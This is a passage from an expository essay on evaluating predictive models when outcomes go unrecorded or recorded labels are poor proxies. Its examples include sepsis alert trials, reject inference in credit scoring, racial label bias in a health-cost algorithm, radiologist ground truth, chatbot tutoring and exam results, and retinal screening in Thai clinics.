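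Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test of whether a model is safe to deploy, and large ones now exist. NEJM Journal Watch summarises one that tested an early-warning system, which applies machine learning to nurses' notes, across 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others. Before that result, withholding the system was easy to justify. If the difference holds up, withholding it from 10,000 patients now would lead to about 40 more deaths.

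In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward eventually gets the alert, in random order, so no ward is held out permanently. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* reports a trial of this kind in 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. The alert used a simple bedside score instead of machine learning. It ran silently in the record system at first, and every two months five more wards began to see it. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2025) reports that patients in wards with visible alerts were about twice as likely to have a doctor order intravenous fluids within 12 hours, and their risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower in relative terms. Emergency resuscitation calls and new kidney replacement therapy became more common. A label based on resuscitation calls would therefore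 have made the alert look harmful.

The same roll-out would have been much harder to interpret without a random order. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) examined 718,000 patients' records from four NHS hospital groups. The unadjusted odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after sepsis screening began. But mortality had already been changing, and after adjustment for that trend, the reduction was significant in only two of the three groups that had introduced a screening tool.

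These trials test a new alert and then stop. Chislett and colleagues wrote in 2024 that standing hold-outs were not yet standard practice, and most designs published since then are still for new tools. For example, *Automated screening for clinically ascertained loss of cerebral functions* (2025) plans a 30-month stepped-wedge trial of software that screens patients with severe brain injury for this loss. After the trial, every participating hospital will have the software.

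But researchers have randomised the removal of a device already in use. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (2025) describes a trial in which wards in the Australian state of Victoria stopped using mobilisation alarms, meant to prevent falls, on a randomised schedule. The trial had a non-inferiority design, which tests whether results without the device are worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. The alarms did not use AI, but the precedent weakens Chislett and colleagues' claim that equipoise exists only when a model is first deployed. An alert that saved lives five years ago may have become less accurate since, or staff may have learned to spot the same patients without it, so doctors could be genuinely unsure whether it still helps.

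That doubt would have to be strong before a hospital withheld sepsis warnings again. Comparing patients with and without warnings is easier at the start, when the hospital can run the alert silently and then introduce it ward by ward in random order. The comparison ends once every ward receives warnings. After that, the hospital has to rely on a correction like that of Ansari and colleagues, using the treatment effect it estimated while some wards were not yet receiving them.

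## When a lender never sees how rejected applicants would have repaid

A lender that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, whereas a hospital that hides an alert still finds out what happens to the patient. Because of this missing data, known as the selective labels problem, lenders train and test each new credit score on the kind of people an earlier score favoured.

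The missing outcomes can far outnumber the recorded ones. LendingClub, an American online lender, published records of its loans and rejections for 2007 to 2018. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses those for 2012, which cover 337,277 rejected applications and 53,367 completed loans, of which 8,644 (16%) ended in default. The default rate among all applicants could have been anywhere from 2%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 89%, if every one would have defaulted. The repayment records alone cannot narrow that range. The application data also differ between the two groups, because the file gives the amount a rejected applicant requested but can give a smaller amount, set by the credit department, for an approved one.

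*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists the same problem in school admissions, hiring and bail, where a judge learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only by releasing the defendant. Traders are better off because they can still see the price of an asset they chose not to buy. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) describes an automated system that keeps recording a crypto token's price after declining to buy it. The recorded price is a real observation, though it may differ from what the system would have got, since its own order could have moved the market.

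Retraining corrects only some of a lender's mistakes. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues point out in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (2021) that it corrects wrong approvals, because the defaults enter the data and the next model rejects similar people. Wrong rejections produce no repayment data, so the model can go on making them forever. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis add in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) that if a score overstates one group's risk, the lender approves fewer people from that group and learns less about them, so later scores can repeat or worsen the error.

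### Missing at random and missing not at random

How much the approved borrowers can reveal about everyone else depends on why the lender rejected people. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, apply a standard distinction from statistics. Write *x* for what the lender's data contain about an applicant, *y* for whether the applicant would default and *a* for whether the lender approves the loan. Outcomes are missing at random if

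P(*a* | *x*, *y*) = P(*a* | *x*)

so that, among people with the same data, approval has nothing to do with who would default. This is the case when a lender always follows one score and uses no other information. The name is misleading, since the lender need not have done anything by chance.

If accepted and rejected applicants who look identical to the model would repay at different rates, outcomes are missing not at random. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of a lender whose staff reject applicants with a County Court Judgment, a British court order to pay a debt, when the model's data don't include such judgments. Suppose 100 applicants look identical to the model. Eighty have no judgment, and 10% of them would default. Twenty have one, and half of them would default. Staff reject the 20, so the lender sees eight defaults among 80 loans and would expect two among the 20, when in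 fact ten of them would default.

Lenders usually can't tell which situation they are in, because their data lacks the information that would settle it. Even the better case is difficult if the lender applies a strict cut-off. LendingClub's minimum in 2012 was 660 on the FICO scale, a common American credit score. With no borrowers below 660, predicting how applicants below that line would repay requires assuming that the pattern above it continues.

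### Guessing the missing outcomes

Reject inference means estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid and using the estimates to build a better score. The crudest method counts them all as defaulters. Parcelling divides them into bands by score and assigns each band a default rate, which an analyst can set higher than the rate among approved applicants in the same band. Reweighting leaves the rejected applicants out and gives more weight to approved ones who resemble them. Heckman models estimate approval and default together to allow for hidden factors that affect both.

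Kozodoi and colleagues developed a more selective method. It first removes the rejected applicants who least resemble approved ones, because guesses about them would be unreliable. It also removes those who most resemble approved applicants, because they would add little. A simple model then labels the remaining applicants for whom its predictions are most confident, and a more powerful model trains on the enlarged data. The process repeats until the score stops improving.

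All of these methods get their information about rejected applicants from approved ones or from an analyst's judgement. In the court-judgment example, the lender can't learn the 50% default rate among the other 20 from the 80 repayment histories. An analyst might guess it, but the lender couldn't check the guess. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* cites a 2004 study of consumer credit by Crook and Banasik, who tested the assumption behind such corrections and found that it held only under narrow conditions.

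Statisticians can recover outcomes that are missing not at random if they have a "shadow variable", a recorded fact that helps predict default but doesn't separately affect approval once the default outcome and the rest of the data are known. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, explains why lenders are unlikely to have one. A lender that wants to avoid defaults will use any fact that predicts them, and a fact it uses to approve loans can't be a shadow variable. Bücker reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and found no usable shadow variable in its data or in a second, much larger dataset.

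### What a random sample costs and reveals

The alternative is to lend to some of the people the score rejects. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications and approves 6,000. It earns $150 on each repaid loan and loses $600 on each default, so it breaks even when 20% of borrowers default. Approved borrowers default 5% of the time, leaving a profit of $675,000. The lender then picks 200 of the 4,000 rejected applicants at random and gives them loans on the usual terms.

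If 60 of the 200 default, the lender loses $36,000 on them and earns $21,000 on the other 140. The sample therefore costs $15,000, or 2.2% of the profit. From it, the lender estimates that 30% of rejected applicants would default, with a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 36%. The whole interval is above the break-even rate, so rejecting them as a group was the right decision.

The lender can scale up the sample as a hospital does with its hold-out group. Each of the 200 represents 20 rejected applicants, so about 1,200 of the 4,000 would have defaulted, compared with 300 of the 6,000 approved. By using the score, the lender rejected about 80% of all the defaulters. It could not have worked this out from its ordinary loans, however many it made.

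The cut-off could still be in the wrong place. Suppose the lender instead draws its 200 from the 1,000 rejected applicants closest to the cut-off, and 32 of them (16%) default. The lender makes a profit of $6,000 on these loans, and would make about $30,000 by lending to all 1,000. But the confidence interval for the default rate runs from 11% to 21% and just includes the break-even rate, so a cautious lender would want a few hundred more loans before moving the cut-off. It would also have to wait for the loans to reach the end of their terms.

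Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested this kind of exploration on three real-world datasets. Approving 2% to 5% of rejected applicants was enough to diagnose how badly past decisions had distorted the data, at almost no cost. They also found that accuracy, the usual measure, is a poor basis for deciding whether to explore, because it favors no exploration even though exploring improves the quality of the lender's rejections.

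A lender can learn faster by choosing which applicants to approve than by approving them at random. Pacchiano and colleagues add each new applicant to the training data as if the applicant had already repaid, retrain the model, and approve the loan if the retrained model predicts repayment. In their tests, this method was three to five times as likely to overturn a wrong rejection as a correct one. But because the method favours promising applicants, the default rate among those it approves doesn't show how often rejected applicants in general would default. To find out how good its score is, a lender still needs to approve some applicants it would otherwise reject, choosing them at random with known probabilities.

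### Monedo's 1,967 unscored loans

Monedo, a financial technology company that made small consumer loans in Spain, granted some loans at random without using its score. Kozodoi and colleagues, some of whom worked there, had data on 59,593 applications from 2013 to 2019. Monedo had approved 39,579 and rejected 18,047 based on their scores, and had granted the other 1,967 at random. A loan counted as bad if the customer fell behind on payments for at least three months in a row. Of the loans approved by score, 39% were bad, compared with 66% of the random ones.

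The sample is large enough to put the second figure between about 64% and 68%. Monedo had historically approved 20% to 40% of applicants. If the random sample represents the same mix of people, then 73% to 84% of those it rejected would have been bad borrowers. The score helped screen out bad borrowers, but it also turned away a fair number of people who would have repaid.

Kozodoi and colleagues also simulated a lender whose applicants' true outcomes they knew, to measure how misleading it can be to test a credit score only on approved applicants. In each of 500 rounds, the lender approved the applicants with the lowest predicted risk, observed their repayment and retrained its score. The researchers then estimated the bad-loan rate among the 20% to 40% of applicants whom the score ranked safest. The estimate was 1.4% when they used previously approved applicants and about 21% when they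 used a representative sample. The first estimate was so much lower because it covered the safest people in a group that earlier scores had already judged safe.

Their remedy, Bayesian evaluation, keeps the rejected applicants in the test. It uses an existing score to estimate each one's chance of default, draws an outcome at random with that probability, and calculates the new score's performance. It repeats this many times and averages the results. In the simulation, this cut the typical error in the estimated bad-loan rate from 0.20 to 0.09, which is still large. On Monedo's data, the typical error in the estimated area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well the score ranks borrowers by risk, fell from 0.123 to 0.011.

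Reject inference achieved less. A score trained only on approved applicants had an AUC of 0.798 on the random sample. The best method, which Kozodoi and colleagues developed, raised the AUC to 0.817 and lowered the bad-loan rate among the applicants ranked safest from 23.9% to 22.1%. Only four of the nine methods they tried did better overall than ignoring rejected applicants. Counting every rejected applicant as a defaulter reduced the AUC to 0.668.

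The estimated profits show the same difference. Reject inference raised the return on each dollar lent by up to 2.1 percentage points, while using Bayesian evaluation to choose the approval rate raised it by up to 5.7. Both figures depend on assumed loan sizes and interest rates, so comparing them is more informative than either number alone. Evaluation plausibly matters more because a slightly worse score costs a lender a little on each loan, while a lender that believes its bad-loan rate is close to zero may approve far too many people.

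Bayesian evaluation also relies on a guess about rejected applicants, and Kozodoi and colleagues needed the 1,967 random loans to show that it worked at Monedo. Their simulations suggest that the method gives better estimates than leaving rejected applicants out, even when the existing score is poor. A lender without a random sample therefore has a good reason to use it, but cannot check the result.

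### A second look for rejected applicants in South Africa

Random approvals can also show whether a loan is good for the borrower. For *Expanding Credit Access* (2007), Karlan and Zinman worked with a South African company that made small loans to low-income workers. The usual loan lasted four months at an annual rate of 200%, and the median loan in the experiment was $127, or 40% of the median borrower's gross monthly income. Senior managers suspected that branch staff were rejecting too many applicants.

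The experiment ran in eight branches for two months from September 2004. Loan officers divided the new applicants they rejected into 705 clearly unsuitable cases and 787 marginal ones. A computer program then randomly chose 325 of the marginal applicants for the officers to approve. Those with better credit scores had a one in two chance of being chosen, and the rest had one in four. The officers' pay gave them a reason to avoid risky loans, and they approved only 172 (53%) of the chosen applicants.

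These 172 borrowers are not a random sample of rejected applicants, or even of marginal ones, because the loan officers picked them. So Karlan and Zinman compared all 325 randomly chosen applicants with the 462 others, whether or not they got loans, and adjusted for the different odds of being chosen in each band of credit scores.

Borrowers repaid 71.5% of the marginal loans in full, compared with 76.4% of ordinary first loans. After staff costs, the lender made an estimated profit of 201 rand ($32) on each marginal loan, compared with 284 rand on an ordinary first loan. With so few marginal loans, their true average profit could be anywhere from about 106 to 297 rand, and the gap in profit could be due to chance. The credit score was little help within the marginal group, where borrowers with lower scores repaid in full slightly more often than those with higher ones.

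Six to twelve months after the applications, a survey firm with no ties to the lender interviewed 626 of the 787 households. Neither the firm nor the households knew about the experiment, and both thought the interviews were for a general survey of family finances. This is about as independent as evidence on borrowers gets by the tests of selection and recording.

Applicants chosen for a second look were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job. Their households were 5.8 points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month, and 7.4 points more likely to be above the poverty line, though the last result was less certain. Only about half of the chosen applicants got loans, so the effect on those who did was probably about twice as large. All the applicants had jobs when they applied, and the loans may have helped them keep them, for instance by paying for transport to work.

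Some of the effects were good, but a combined measure of stress and depression was 0.15 standard deviations worse among the chosen applicants. That result was borderline significant and came from only about 250 people, partly because a software fault had skipped the questions for many respondents.

The lender could not have learned any of this from its repayment records. They would have shown 172 customers whose repayment was slightly worse than usual, but not that some had kept a job because of the loan or that others were under more strain. The records also didn't include people who had gone without a loan, so the lender had no one to compare its customers with. A customer who repays on time may also have borrowed elsewhere to do it. In the survey, paying off other debts was the most common use of borrowed money, at 28% of loans.

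Credit-bureau records gave some evidence against the worry that expensive loans would trap people in debt later. After one and two years, the chosen applicants were seven to eight percentage points more likely to have a credit score than the other applicants, and their scores were no lower. But the experiment covered one lender in one market, where rejected applicants often could not borrow elsewhere, and an extra loan may do less good in markets where they can.

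### Losses, defaults and the law

Lenders' first objection is the cost. Keswani and colleagues address it by capping the share of approved loans that default in each round of lending. In the earlier example, 5% of approved borrowers default and 30% of rejected applicants would. A 6% cap on the whole portfolio would allow 250 random loans, more than the 200 the lender wanted.

Smaller loans would also limit the losses, but someone who repays $200 might not have managed $1,000. Approving only people near the cut-off costs less and may even pay for itself, as the South African loans did, but the lender learns nothing about people further down. Karlan and Zinman's experiment, for example, could not show how the 705 applicants whom loan officers had ruled out would have repaid. A compromise is to give everyone some chance of approval, with better odds near the cut-off, and weight the results accordingly.

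The harm to borrowers is a harder objection to answer. In the worked example, the lender's experiment leads 60 people into default. The South African lender pursued defaulters with phone calls, court summonses and deductions from wages, and reported them to credit bureaus. The average applicant may have benefited, but Karlan and Zinman report only averages and do not show how the defaulters fared. Applicants did not know that the decision was partly random. In a later version of the paper, Karlan and Zinman (2008) add that the lender did not disclose the annual interest rate, which South African law did not require it to disclose.

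In the lender's defence, the randomly approved borrowers had asked for a loan, and in the example 140 of the 200 repay it. Rejection also harms people who would have repaid, though nobody records that harm. A lender could also commit not to pursue these borrowers or report their defaults, without telling them until the loans ended. People who know that default has no consequences may be less inclined to repay, and the sample would then overstate the risk.

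In the United States, lenders must also comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination by race, sex and certain other characteristics and requires lenders to give reasons for a rejection. A lottery with the same odds for everyone with the same score doesn't treat anyone differently because of race or sex, and the lender can still explain a rejection by the factors behind the score. Exploration aimed at a group rejected too often under earlier scores is harder to reconcile with the law. Keswani and colleagues' method allows such targeting, which would supply the information the lender most lacks. But targeting could make group membership part of the credit decision, which the law restricts.

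It is hard to say how many lenders now explore this way. Monedo's data end in 2019, and the South African lender merged into a bank in 2005 before it could act on its results. In newer work, Scarone and Baeza-Yates tested their proposal on existing datasets, and *Balancing Performance and Inclusion* presents another method of reject inference. Some lenders may well be taking random samples without publishing them, because competitors would also benefit from knowing which rejected applicants would repay.

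## When the recorded measure differs from what people experience

A lender that approves some applicants at random learns whether people it would normally reject repay their loans, but not how the loans affect their lives. Karlan and Zinman needed a household survey to find that out. Hospitals and schools have the same problem when they record spending instead of illness, a radiologist's grade instead of pain, or homework marks instead of learning.

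Proxy error is the gap between a recorded quantity and the one it stands for. Write *H* for the quantity that matters, *Y* for the proxy and *e* for the error, so that *Y* = *H* + *e*. A model that learns to predict *Y* from a person's data *x* ends up with

E(*Y* | *x*) = E(*H* | *x*) + E(*e* | *x*)

where E stands for the average. If the errors average zero among people with the same data, the last term disappears, and a large dataset smooths them out. If the errors lean the same way for a whole group, the last term stays, however many records the developer collects. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls this label bias.

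Suppose two equally large groups of patients are equally ill, and each patient needs $10,000 of care a year. The first group lives near a hospital and gets all of it, while the second lives far away and gets $8,000 worth. More records only bring a spending model's estimate for the second group closer to $8,000. Extra inputs can make the model worse at judging illness. Without the patients' addresses, it would predict about $9,000 for everyone and correctly rank the groups as equally ill. Adding the addresses improves its spending predictions but makes it rank the distant patients as healthier. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs matters when the label is biased.

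Monitoring doesn't reveal the problem, because the distant patients go on to spend $8,000, as the model predicted. A hold-out group doesn't reveal it either. Suppose the hospital starts driving distant patients to their appointments and leaves some out at random for comparison. The patients with transport get healthier, and their spending rises to $9,000, while the hold-out group still spends $8,000. The comparison is fair, but a hospital that uses spending to measure illness would conclude that the drivers had made people sicker. An error that is the same in both groups cancels out when they are compared, but the hospital can't tell from spending records whether it is the same. To find out, someone has to measure *H* in another way for at least some of the same people.

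### Health spending in place of health need

American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose who gets a place. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary-care patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical spending in the next. The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

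The algorithm looked fair when judged by cost, its own label. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995, and costs were similar at other scores too. The researchers then linked the scores to diagnoses, laboratory results and blood-pressure readings in the hospital's records. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

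The two measures differed because Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, and distrust of the health system. An accurate forecast of spending would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were relative to White patients.

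To estimate how this affected the programme, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. An algorithm in actual use could not have matched this result, because the simulation used health records from the year the score was meant to predict.

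For a fairer test of changing the label, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different thing. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The group picked by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 14.8% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 10.5% for the total-cost model's group. It also accounted for less of the spending, 12.1% compared with 16.5%, which is a drawback because the programme was partly meant to save money.

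Doctors who knew the patients corrected very little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had chosen those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer evidently had the data to find the problem on its own, but finding it required comparing the scores with a measure other than spending.

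A count of diagnosed conditions is also a proxy for health. People who seldom see a doctor have fewer chances to be diagnosed, and the Black patients had fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9. The true gap in health may well have been wider than the measured one.

Finding such a gap takes few people. If the number of conditions has a standard deviation of three, about 140 patients from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of one condition between the groups. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) describes AEquity, a method for spotting a distorted label in a small sample. In a test on health-claims data, 1,024 patients, or 3% of the total, were enough to identify the least biased of the same three labels. But AEquity can only choose among labels already recorded, and a hospital's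 claims data may contain nothing about how patients feel.

### Knee pain that radiologists' grades missed

In 2021, a team that included two researchers from the spending study trained a model on patients' own reports of knee pain. Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than White patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally bad. Earlier research had tended to attribute the difference to causes outside the knee, such as stress. But the usual scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, was decades old and came from work on White British patients, so it might have missed physical causes of pain in other people.

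The researchers had X-rays of 4,172 Americans who had the disease or were at high risk of it. Each patient had also filled in a questionnaire about pain in each knee during activities such as straightening it fully. The researchers trained a neural network on data from 2,877 of them to predict the pain score from the X-ray alone, and tested it on the other 1,295.

Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Among patients with the same radiologist's grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade explained 9% of the original gap (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%). Among patients with the same network prediction, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network explained 43% (33% to 56%). The network also explained more of the gap in pain between richer and poorer patients (32%, compared with 16% for the grade) and between patients with and without a college degree (30%,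 compared with 8%).

A patient's mood affects their answers on a questionnaire, but the X-ray was the network's only input, so mood differences unrelated to the image mostly average out in training. A more serious worry is that the network might have inferred race from the X-ray and predicted more pain for Black patients on that basis. The team found that it still predicted pain better than the grade did among patients of the same race. Including Black patients in the training data also helped explain more of the racial gap in pain. A network trained without them explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, while networks trained on mixed samples of the same size explained 4.9 times as much on average.

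The choice of measure could affect who gets a new knee. Under a rule that requires severe pain and severe damage, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify if radiologists graded the damage and 22% if the network did. The researchers did not test whether operating on the additional knees would relieve the pain. The network also could not replace the questionnaire, because it explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade.

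### High accuracy against uncertain labels

Developers train many commercial imaging tools on radiologists' opinions, which they often call "ground truth". The term has been used in remote sensing since the 1960s. According to *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction* (2026), one definition in that field is information measured directly on the ground, as opposed to interpreted from data collected at a distance. By that definition, a biopsy comes close to ground truth, but a radiologist's reading of a scan does not.

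Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf followed managers at a large American hospital for 11 months in 2019 as they decided whether to adopt five imaging tools (*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, 2021). The 23 managers, most of them also practising radiologists, began with the developers' published scores, which were high, and then ran their own pilots.

| Tool | Developers' label | Developers' score | Hospital's label in its pilot |
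|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from a hand X-ray | Average of three radiologists' opinions | 0.99 | Average of two radiologists' opinions |
| Outline of a brain tumour | One expert's outline, which a neuroradiologist then approved | 0.79 to 0.91 | One neuroradiologist's outline |
| Urgency of a chest X-ray | Four radiologists' diagnoses | 0.85 to 0.97 | Two radiologists' consensus |
| Cancer on a mammogram | Biopsy within 120 days | 0.93 | Mostly one radiologist's opinion |
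| Cancer on breast ultrasound | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis after a year | 0.88 | Mostly one radiologist's opinion |

The scores are areas under the curve, except for the tumour tool, whose score measures how well two outlines match. All five tools did worse in the pilots than the managers had expected. When the managers looked for reasons, they found that the radiologists who read cases for the mammogram tool had worked without the patients' earlier images, which radiologists would always consult in practice. The managers then began to doubt their own labels, and one said, "Is the radiologist right? We don't know!"

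Suppose experts mislabel 10% of cases. A model that is always right would then score 90% against their labels, and a model that repeated all their mistakes would score 100%. A high score shows that a model agrees with the experts, so it can't support a claim that the model is better than they are.

The hospital's pilots also had this weakness. The developers of the two breast tools had checked them against biopsies and follow-up, while the hospital relied mainly on a single radiologist's opinion, so some of the tools' apparent errors may have been the radiologist's. One manager pointed out that it takes at least a year to learn whether a negative result was wrong. Following patients for that long would have given a much better answer, but the hospital would have had to wait and pay for it.

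The managers eventually moved towards adopting the bone-age, tumour and chest tools, the three whose labels were no better than opinion, and remained unsure about the breast tools. Lebovitz and colleagues report sensible reasons for this. Existing ways of measuring tumours and bone age were so unreliable that even a flawed tool might improve on them. The chest tool only changed the order in which radiologists looked at images, so its mistakes would do less harm.

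### Better practice scores and worse exam scores

Schools can check a proxy for learning by testing pupils without the software. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the pupils practised, and they then sat a closed-book exam on similar problems. The researchers randomly assigned classes to three practice groups. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which was given the correct solutions and instructed to offer hints instead of answers.

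After each exam, pupils rated how much they had learned and how well they had done. The table combines the scores with these ratings, which come from the earlier working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The ratings are given as each chatbot group's difference from the textbook group, in standard deviations of the pupils' underlying opinion.

| | Practice score | Exam score | Rating of own learning | Rating of own exam |
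|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% | – | – |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% | +0.07 | +0.13 |

In relative terms, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made no measurable difference to exam scores. A company that saw only the practice scores would have counted both products as successes.

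Many pupils asked GPT Base for the answer. It was right only 51% of the time, but Bastani and colleagues conclude that the harm came mainly from pupils relying on it rather than from its errors. Current models would rarely get these problems wrong, so they would probably raise practice scores further, which would make those scores an even worse guide to what pupils could do alone.

The pupils' ratings did not reflect most of this. Pupils with GPT Tutor rated their exam performance higher than the textbook group rated its own, though the two groups scored the same. Pupils with GPT Base scored lower than the textbook group but did not rate themselves significantly lower. They may still have noticed part of the loss, because the 95% confidence interval for their rating of their own learning runs from −0.24 to 0.08, and their exam scores were about 0.2 standard deviations lower.

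The ratings did contain some information. Pupils whose grades the previous year were one standard deviation higher rated their exam performance 0.28 standard deviations higher, but their learning only 0.10 higher. They seem to have had a fair idea of how good they were at maths, but much less idea of what a particular lesson had taught them.

The exam is also a proxy, because it came straight after the practice and could not measure what pupils remembered later. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) that the long-term effects needed much more work. PPC Land describes a 2026 working paper that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for a longer period, 30 months. With AI, homework scores rose by 18% and closed-book exam scores fell by 20%. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost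 takes two full years* adds that the full loss on entrance exams took about two years to appear. The study was not a randomised experiment, so other differences between pupils who used AI and those who did not could explain some of the fall.

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, compare self-reports with behaviour on a larger scale. Ten years of records from ALEKS, a maths program, show that students now spend less time on problems and build less knowledge from them, although surveys had suggested that generative AI had barely changed how students study. On a dashboard, the faster work could look like progress. According to FutureEd's *From the Field*, the change appeared only in problems that are easy to give to a chatbot, and it vanished when someone supervised the students. The researchers could not see the students using AI, so this pattern is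 their main evidence that AI was the cause.

### When a person's own report is the best measure

Like spending, expert grades and practice scores, self-reports are proxies and can mislead. People answer differently after a bad night's sleep, or when they expect a treatment to work. Randomisation balances the bad nights between groups, but it doesn't balance expectations if people know which treatment they are getting, as the Turkish pupils did.

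People who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 400 of 1,000 discharged patients are in severe pain. If 60% of them and 30% of the other patients answer a survey, the hospital gets 420 replies, and 57% of these report severe pain, although the true share is 40%. If the patients in the worst pain are too ill to answer, the survey may understate the share instead. Even in the Turkish classrooms, the researchers had ratings of learning for only 91% of the exam results, and answers to the last survey question for 81%.

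How much these problems matter depends on what people are reporting. Pain is an experience, so a normal X-ray can't show that a patient isn't in pain. If good news makes a knee hurt less, a lower pain score is correct. But patients may forget how bad last week's pain was, play it down in front of a doctor, or exaggerate it to get an operation. A hospital can reduce these errors by having someone with no say in the treatment ask about today's pain. Replacing the question with an X-ray would only bring back the original proxy error.

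A pupil who feels confident about fractions but can't add two of them without help has not learned to add fractions. A fair exam is therefore better evidence of learning than the pupil's opinion, although nerves or a badly worded question can distort the result. Pupils are still worth asking about things the exam can't show, such as whether they copied the answers or found a hint confusing.

Many questionnaires cover both experiences and abilities. When a patient recovering from knee surgery reports being able to climb the stairs, a physiotherapist can check by watching, but only the patient can say how much it hurts.

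## How developers of medical AI learn from patients and clinics

Developers of medical AI usually work far from the patients whose care it changes. They can learn about those patients by visiting clinics, calling people after treatment, putting a feedback button in the product, employing patients as advisers or running a trial. Clinic visits and feedback buttons can provide information within days, but mostly from staff. Asking patients themselves takes longer and costs more.

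### Watching nurses screen eyes in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if nobody catches the damage early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, which could take up to ten weeks, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review. Google had built a model that read such photographs with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

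*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) is an early field study of such a system in use. Over eight months, Google's researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai. They watched nurses screen patients, interviewed nurses and technicians, and studied how the nurses worked without the model. Most nurses said they could recognise a diseased retina but not judge how severe the disease was. One said of the doctors, "They don't believe us," and several hoped the model's results would support their readings when doctors dismissed them.

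The model did not grade pictures below a set quality. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and it rejected more than a fifth of their pictures. If a model rejects 20 of every 100 pictures, 90% accuracy on the rest means that only 72 of the 100 get a correct result.

A patient whose picture the model rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections also caused delays because the system had to upload each picture. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because a referral would cost them time, money and travel. This discouragement probably affected the accuracy study running alongside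 the fieldwork, since people who lived far away would have been less likely to join.

A test on stored photographs could not have revealed the queues, the journeys or the nurses' reluctance. The visits also led to a change during the study. Beede (2020) writes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review rejected pictures alongside the patient's medical records, so that patients travelled only if they needed to.

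*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model remained accurate when tested on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites. It detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the same images. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines referrals for eye disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so it doesn't show how many patients travelled because of a bad photograph.

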